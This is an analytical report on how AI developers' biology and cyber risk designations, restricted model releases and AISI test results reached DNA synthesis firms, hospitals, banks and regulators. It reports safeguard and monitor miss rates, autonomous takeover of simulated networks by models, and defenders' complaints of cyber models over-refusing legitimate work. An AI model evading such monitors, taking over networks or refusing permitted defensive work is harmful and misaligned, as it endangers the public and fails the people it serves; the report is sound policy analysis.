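OpenAI gave a more explicit warning on 18 June 2025, when it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach the High threshold in biology. It did not name a model or give a date.

OpenAI released the model, ChatGPT agent, 29 days later, on 17 July. It can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI treated it as High because earlier models had been close to that level, and several small improvements together could take a model past it. Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 had feared that this kind of gradual progress would never trigger a warning.

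The test results pointed in different directions:

- On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, it beat the 63% that marked the 80th percentile of PhD experts, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus.
- SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
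- Specialists from Signature Science, which works on national security, found no significant help with designing new threats beyond what existing resources offered.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also thought that beginners would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

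Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted a company representative who wanted "near perfection" from the safeguards. According to the system card, the model gave unsafe answers to about 12% of difficult prompts written by specialists. A monitoring system then reviewed the model's answers. In a separate test on difficult examples, it missed about 16% of those it should have caught. If the two failures were independent, roughly 2% of difficult prompts would produce an unsafe answer that the monitor missed (0.12 × 0.16). The true share could be higher, since a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards may also be harder for the monitor to catch. OpenAI also relied on banning users, because it expected that anyone making a weapon would need to question the model for weeks or months.

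About a third of what the monitor flagged in that test was harmless. OpenAI accepted such false alarms to be cautious, and was building a trusted access programme to give vetted biologists more detailed answers. It soon applied the same designation to GPT-5's reasoning model, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

### What biological defenders heard

DNA synthesis companies may be the most important defenders against a biological weapon designed with AI, because a design is harmless until somebody makes it. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company can compare an ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer is suspicious, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. Public health laboratories look for outbreaks after these checks have failed, and biosecurity agencies set the rules and pay for much of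 the preparation.

Government bodies received the warnings most directly. OpenAI worked with CAISI, UK AISI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, and in July 2025 it held a biodefence summit for "a select group of government researchers and NGOs". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, approved of both the precautionary designation and the summit, and called such caution essential. OpenAI's description of the guests did not mention DNA synthesis companies or local public health laboratories.

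Those defenders could read the public forecast, which suggested screening DNA orders more strictly, detecting new pathogens earlier, hardening infrastructure against biological threats, and investing more in biosecurity. These are sensible aims, but a synthesis company could not tell from them which sequences to add to its database. OpenAI revealed more than Anthropic about the danger it had in mind, because its system card describes a study of how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. A laboratory could take that as a reason to check how much respiratory testing it can handle.

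More practical help came on 29 May 2026, when, according to the Miami Herald, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted researchers and agencies free access to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI had introduced this model for biological research in April, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists among the first users Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening software for DNA orders, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and CEPI, an international coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics. At the launch, 316 days after the ChatGPT agent designation, Fourth Eon was about to start testing the model.

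### Did screening change?

The warnings came while the US government was rewriting its rules on DNA screening. Its guidance had been voluntary since 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House science office (OSTP) directed agencies to require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. On 5 May 2025, 17 days before Anthropic released Opus 4, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

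The order allowed 90 days for the replacement, so it was due in early August 2025. Legis1, citing the Congressional Research Service, reported that the replacement had not appeared by July 2026. A company that wanted to respond to the AI developers' warnings therefore had no settled federal standard to follow for most of the following year.

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for DNA synthesis. Synthesis companies would have to screen both orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026).

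That June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined the campaign. They and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA asked Congress in an open letter to make screening mandatory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). NSCEB (2026), the national commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. The text in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* also covers DNA-making equipment, which matters because a laboratory with its own machine does not need to order DNA. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, presented the letter as a rare truce among competitors.

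This warning was easier to act on than the designations. It named one measure and the people who could require it, and it had the support of companies that would have to carry it out. But it came almost a year after OpenAI's forecast. Christine Wormuth, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's president, signed because voluntary measures left dangerous gaps, even though many companies already screened (Wormuth). A DNA synthesis industry executive added, in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, that a rule without audits or penalties would amount to voluntary guidance.

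A new federal policy eventually appeared, but it applies only to federally funded science and leaves everyone else to Congress, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The federal standard was also due to change on 13 October 2026. Companies had been looking for sequences that resembled those on a government list, but would now have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. AI makes this change more important because a model may help someone design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

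The margin formula gives a rough estimate of how late this was. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open-weight models is for cyber skills. If it also held for biology, criminals would have first been able to download a free equivalent of ChatGPT agent sometime between mid-November 2025 and mid-February 2026.

| | If the lag was 4 months | If the lag was 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time from OpenAI's forecast | 152 days | 244 days |
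| Time from the forecast to the new standard | 482 days | 482 days |
| Margin for a company that waited for the standard | −330 days | −238 days |

A company that improved its screening voluntarily could have been ready much sooner. But its competitors might not have done the same, and a criminal needs only one company to fill the order.

Some of those competitors are outside the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. American rules could still influence them, because foreign companies that want American customers might adopt the same checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this is more likely than a treaty to lead to global screening, and describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply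 chain*, aim for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If these goals are ambitious for 2030, screening probably had large gaps in 2026.

Preparedness for an outbreak may even have weakened. R&D World reported that the president's 2027 budget request would cut $356 million from the federal preparedness agency and end the Hospital Preparedness Program, though it spared the national stockpile and work on vaccines and treatments. This was only a proposal, since Congress decides the budget. But the request came nine months after OpenAI called for stronger biological defences, and a hospital planning for an outbreak would have had to allow for losing the money.

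### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, provides the best direct evidence on whether the models of mid-2025 could help a novice in the laboratory. In this randomised trial, 153 people attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

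This is evidence that a chatbot in 2025 could not turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist. It also fits what OpenAI's experts had said in July 2025, that beginners would still need practical skills.

But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With about 76 people in each group, it had roughly a one in four chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13%. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase, the rate would have had to reach about 22%. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

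The result is consistent with the designations, because Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed only that they could not rule out the danger, and a trial with nine successes cannot rule it out either. The trial also did not test skilled people, whom OpenAI treated as a separate concern. But the result suggests that a defender who read "High" in 2025 as "novices can now do this" would have been mistaken.

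By 2026, more of the concern was about skilled people. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the judgement depends on expert opinion and computer-based tests. It strengthens the case for DNA synthesis companies to screen orders by function, because a skilled group is more likely than a beginner to order a sequence that is not on any list.

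### The cyber designations

OpenAI followed a similar pattern for cyber. On 10 December 2025, it announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

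On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. According to the model's system card, it was the first model OpenAI had treated this way at launch, and the decision was again a precaution.

About six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the next level, Critical, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Anthropic had by then been giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview for four months. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

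### How much notice did defenders get?

Days of notice run from the forecast to the release.

| Model and level | Forecast | Designation | Release | Days of notice | What a defender was told to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 as a precaution | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | Nothing specific |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 | Strengthen DNA screening, detection of new pathogens and infrastructure |
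| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 57 | Use AI tools to check code and fix vulnerabilities |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 (start of rollout) | 27 | Wait for wider access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme |

Defenders got nearly all their advance warning from the forecasts. A defender who waited for the formal designation would have had two days' warning before Astra's rollout began and none before the other three releases.

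In each case the developer soon made the designation it had said was likely. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the same company made both the forecast and the designation, and a precautionary designation does not require proof that the model is dangerous. The forecasts also included no dates or probabilities that an outsider could have checked.

Later events support the cyber forecasts much better than the biological ones. After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network when given only a goal. This is close to the second half of OpenAI's definition of Critical, although nobody was defending the network. In biology, the laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, and no comparable trial has tested the later concern about skilled groups.

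Whether 27 days is enough depends on who is likely to attack. Suppose the hypothetical hospital, which needs 90 days to prepare, started work on 7 August. If ordinary criminals have to wait four to seven months after Astra's release for an open-weight equivalent, the hospital would have 59 to 149 days to spare. The same calculation for GPT-5.3-Codex gives 87 to 179 days. These margins are comfortable if the hospital heard the forecast and knew how to respond. Its technicians could not have known which systems to isolate from the word "Critical" alone, and the NCSC's list of steps for the Zero Energy result did not come until December.

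A capable state does not need to wait for an open-weight model, so the hospital's margin against one was −63 days for Astra and −33 days for GPT-5.3-Codex. In the 27 days before Astra's rollout, the hospital could still have taken unnecessary systems off the internet and rehearsed working on paper. Replacing old equipment takes longer and would have had to start before OpenAI said anything about Astra.

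## April to September 2026: selected defenders get the models first

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and OpenAI expanded its own restricted-release scheme a week later. A restricted release warns defenders that a model is dangerous, as a threshold designation does, but it also lets some of them use the model. A software company that only reads about a model's skill at finding vulnerabilities has to decide whether to believe the developer. If the company can run the model on its own code, it sees the skill for itself and gets a list of flaws to repair.

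### The theory of differential access

A framework for deciding who should get such a model had appeared in June 2025, under the name "differential access". It gives developers three options:

- Promote access. The developer opens the model to everyone and encourages defenders to use it, for example with subsidies. This suits models with modest cyber skills.
- Manage access. The developer checks its users and gives the most trusted ones the most capability. A large security company might use the model with almost no safeguards, while a start-up could only use it to test whether a flaw is real.
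- Deny by default. Only a few carefully checked defenders can use the model, and the developer monitors them constantly. This is for models that could, for example, give a criminal gang the skills of a state.

The choice depends partly on the model's cyber skills, which the framework rates from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). A model's level is its highest score on any kind of task. The choice also depends on the defender's criticality (how much others rely on it) and maturity (how well it can guard the model and put it to use).

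| Type of defender | Criticality | Maturity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Microsoft, Apple, large cloud and security companies, cyber agencies |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many operators of power, water and transport systems |
| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent security researchers, universities |

Keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors come first for access. Microsoft is a keystone defender because its fix for a flaw in Windows can reach more than a billion devices. Force multipliers come second. They would probably be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous, because there are many of them and a developer can't easily supervise them all.

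The hypothetical hospital most closely fits the category of low-maturity critical actors. Giving the model to such an organisation may not help much if its equipment is decades old and none of its staff know how to use AI for security. The framework therefore recommends reaching such organisations through their suppliers and the security companies that protect them.

Defenders also have to fix insecure settings, not just software flaws. The framework examined five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, and attributed all five mainly to misconfiguration, such as remote logins that required only a password. Microsoft cannot correct a hospital's settings by scanning Windows. One of the framework's proposed schemes would address this by having a government or another operator keep the model and use it to run simulated attacks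 on organisations that need testing. The hospital would get the results without running the model itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but some of the news had already leaked. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a misconfigured publishing system had exposed a draft blog post that warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond.

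Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times.

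Anthropic described only vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Attackers learn nothing useful from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April.

The release was close to "deny by default". Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Nearly all the launch partners are keystone defenders, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

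They could use it to scan their own systems and open-source software, and to test their defences with simulated attacks. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation if divided equally. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. This was the only part of the commitment that recipients could spend on staff, since the credits covered only Anthropic's own model.

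Anthropic said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities, but did not say when the discussions began. At least some officials therefore heard about these capabilities before the public did, though outsiders cannot tell how much earlier.

In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the release a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019, but its four partners were research groups that studied the model, while Glasswing's partners used the model to repair products that other people depend on.

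### What the participants found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had each found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Several reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

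Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and these results allow a better check of the model's accuracy. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Security researchers, nearly all from six independent firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities and 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. The model usually identified real flaws but often rated their severity too high. A company with a security team can sort such a list, but a clinic with one technician would need help. Even if every finding were correct, the clinic could not repair its scanner's software.

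The update has no similar breakdown for the partners' 10,000 findings, so the total depends on what the partners and Anthropic reported. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic said it withheld them because they would put users at risk until fixes were widely installed. That justifies hiding a flaw for some months, but Anthropic could have kept its public totals current. Garrity (2026), who has tracked Glasswing since its launch, reports that the company did not update its ledger of disclosed vulnerabilities between 22 May and roughly the start of September.

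On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included operators and suppliers in power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company that makes record software for thousands of hospitals might reach that number, though an ordinary hospital would fall far short of it.

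Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out. A hospital therefore could not check whether its suppliers were among them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of countries that the *Financial Times* got from an unnamed source. The listed countries are friendly to the United States and include Canada, Germany, Japan and India.

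### The bank briefings

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned. Many were already in Washington for an industry meeting, which helps explain how officials gathered them so quickly. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among the launch partners, could not attend.

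| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Bessent and Powell brief the heads of large US banks |
| 10 April | 3 | The Bank of Canada meets the country's major banks and financial firms |
| 10 April | 3 | Bloomberg, citing the *Telegraph*, reports that the Bank of England will meet bank and insurance executives |
| 16 April | 9 | OpenAI names the first organisations in its expanded access programme |
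| 3 September | 149 | OpenAI offers subsidised access to community and regional banks, among others |

The briefing mainly added authority to the warning. A bank's head of security who asks for money to speed up repairs is more likely to get it if the chief executive has just heard about the danger from the Treasury Secretary. The briefing gave the American banks no extra time, because anyone could read Anthropic's announcement the same day. All the banks at the meeting were ones that regulators consider important to the whole financial system, so small banks had to rely on news reports such as Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026), which came out two days later.

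The larger banks soon had a tool as well as the warning. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley among the participants in OpenAI's programme. The list includes four of the five banks that Bloomberg named as attending the briefing, all except Wells Fargo. The banks may have applied before the briefing, so their participation does not prove that it changed anything.

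Officials also described the delay differently from Anthropic. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said the company had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. Both may be true, but a bank estimating its lead time would have wanted to know whether the release depended on finishing the safeguards or on officials being satisfied.

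Kevin Warsh told senators at his confirmation hearing to lead the Federal Reserve that the Fed needed to be proactive about cyber risks from AI models, according to FedScoop. By December, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top bank supervisor, had said that it was working closely with the industry to understand how banks used AI to find and repair vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

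OpenAI had introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. On 14 April it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective checks, such as proof of identity, which it could increasingly automate.

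The programme later became part of Daybreak, which has had two levels of access since August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red is for specialists who need to prove that an attack would work, and includes models trained for that purpose. With standard access as a third level, the scheme closely resembles "manage access".

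The access levels differ greatly in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed only 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, not just OpenAI's.

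According to OpenAI's help page in November, an individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, prove their identity, and sign in with a physical security key. Red is open only to approved businesses and other organisations. Organisations must describe their security work and the systems they plan to use, and may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Neither meeting the requirements nor buying a contract guarantees approval. Blue users get only the standard version of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI placed at its Critical level, so most approved defenders cannot use its advanced cyber skills.

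Joining may also carry a legal risk. OpenAI's terms for the programme remove the usual limits on a customer's liability. A hospital's lawyers might object even if its technicians wanted the model.

Some applicants complained on OpenAI's forum that the checks did not work properly. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user describes losing access without explanation after one day. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes a user who lost access in July when a paid plan lapsed, bought a new plan, and could not get verified again. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company writes that OpenAI's system rejected him after he passed its identity check, although Anthropic's equivalent programme had verified him instantly. These are a few unconfirmed accounts, and people whose applications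 go smoothly rarely post about it. But two of the three wrote that OpenAI's support staff could not override or escalate the decision, which is a problem for a defender who loses access during an incident and needs someone to restore it.

Daybreak was much larger than Glasswing, though most of its users had weaker tools.

| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| How defenders get in | Anthropic selects organisations | Individuals and organisations apply, and OpenAI approves them |
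| Size | About 50 organisations in April, with about 150 more from June | Thousands of people in 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September |
| Support | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help |

OpenAI announced the $1 billion on 3 September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), and wanted defenders to use it within six months. The company gave priority to those with few resources, including water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. It also began a pilot with MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for state and local governments, to train an initial group of public-sector and water system defenders. For critical organisations with little security capability, this training may be more useful than access to the models.

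### Should a company choose who is protected?

Under both schemes, a private company decides which defenders get help first. A bank in Glasswing could scan its systems with Mythos Preview while a competitor outside it could not, and Anthropic did not have to explain its choice. Partners may become paying customers when their credits run out, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in whom it chooses. OpenAI's criteria are more open, but they include an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which OpenAI has to judge.

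The reply is that releasing the model to everyone would have given attackers its capabilities immediately. In May, Anthropic stated that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. If the model had been released to everyone on 7 April, a defender who needed 90 days to prepare would have had a margin of −90 days. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic estimate that a comparable open-weight model did not arrive until about five months later, around 7 September. That was sooner than Anthropic expected in June, when it predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

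| Defender | Access begins | Lead time | Margin if it needs 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partner | 7 April or earlier | At least 153 days | At least 63 days |
| Hospital software company admitted in June | 2 June | 97 days | 7 days |
| Water utility that waited for OpenAI's subsidy | 3 September | 4 days | −86 days |

The defenders with the fewest resources got help last. However, the table measures lead time from the day each defender could use a model, and all three could have started general preparations in April. The utility could also have applied to OpenAI earlier at its own expense.

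Some of the benefit reached defenders outside the schemes. Everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 fixes, and a hospital gains more from repairs to Windows than it would from scanning Windows for flaws. This is a good reason to start with keystone defenders, provided they repair what they find and others install the updates. But that approach doesn't help a hospital whose main weakness is a badly configured remote login.

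Admitting more defenders also increases the risk of misuse. If each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance that at least one will do so is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. A hijacked account is less serious than a stolen model, because the developer can close it, and OpenAI limits the danger by giving most users the weaker level. But a developer that admitted the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would need such tools could not have kept attackers out.

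The case for restricting Mythos Preview in April is therefore strong, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should have chosen the defenders alone. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Until one exists, developers could publish their selection criteria, explain refusals and let applicants appeal to a person. Foreign defenders' access would still depend on the US government, whose order cut off foreign users in 2026.

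The two companies' methods had moved closer together by October, when Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply. Many hospitals will never apply to either company, and their more realistic route is through a supplier. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak users to serve outside customers, but it has a separate programme for security companies, which it expanded in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). By September, these partners were announcing more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak's models, so a hospital could get some of the benefit from a company it already pays to watch its network.

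## April to September 2026: how institute findings reached sector defenders

Most defenders never had access to Claude Mythos Preview, so they relied on others to test it and tell them what to do. In Britain, AISI tested the model, and ministers, regulators and the NCSC passed on the warning. Their letters and statements are public, so readers can trace one finding most of the way from the test to a hospital.

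### The test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network by itself. The test, The Last Ones, is a 20-hour, 32-step attack that runs from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI later gave the same test to GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected better results with more.

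The test conditions favoured the model. It started with access to the network, whereas a real attacker would first have to break in or steal a password. Nobody was defending the network, many common security tools were missing, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

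An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed about 66% of the time. A hospital that monitors its network might notice the first failure and stop the second attempt.

AISI published results for a newer version of the model on 13 May, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a clearer sign of progress because no model had completed it before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*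 describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, the earlier version had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers, so a power company could learn little from that result about the safety of its control equipment.

AISI later called its April work pre-deployment testing, but neither post gives the date AISI received the model. It published the April results after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April and by 21 April. Many Project Glasswing partners also had early access, so AISI may not have had the model before they did.

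### From the test to a ministers' letter

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, government ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told British business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before.

The ministers left out the success rate and the limits of the test. They also wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow roughly sixfold in a year, while doubling every 4 months would mean eightfold growth. The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, but a reader of the letter could not have known how uncertain the figure was.

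Kendall and Jarvis asked boards to discuss cyber security regularly and rehearse their response to a serious attack. They also recommended Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which notifies organisations of potential attacks. They acknowledged that these were the same measures the government recommended against ordinary attacks.

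The NCSC had begun advising defenders before Anthropic's announcement. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post with the NCSC on how defenders could use AI to strengthen their systems, detect intrusions and automate their response. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, published another post alongside the ministers' letter. According to The Record, he expected AI to expose organisations that had not taken appropriate steps to protect themselves. techUK, a technology trade association, then circulated the letter and the NCSC's posts.

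A more specific warning came on 1 May. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI uncovered more flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. A hospital could prepare before any particular update arrived by deciding, for example, who would install updates at short notice and which scanners it could switch off for an evening.

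The British relay was not unusually fast. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from Canada's financial supervisor, discussed Mythos Preview in April. On 23 April, New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, advised senior leaders and network defenders in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026).

### Which sectors heard?

The clearest connection between AISI's test and a sector is a letter of 21 April from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to operators of essential services. The letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), links to AISI's evaluation but describes the model as "incrementally more capable" than its predecessors, where the ministers had written "substantially". Either adverb is defensible, because AISI had called the model a step up at a time when models were already improving rapidly. But an operator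 that received only one of the letters would have got a different idea of the urgency depending on which one it was. Black's letter had more force than the ministers' because she reminded operators of their security duties and told them that Ofcom would check on their progress.

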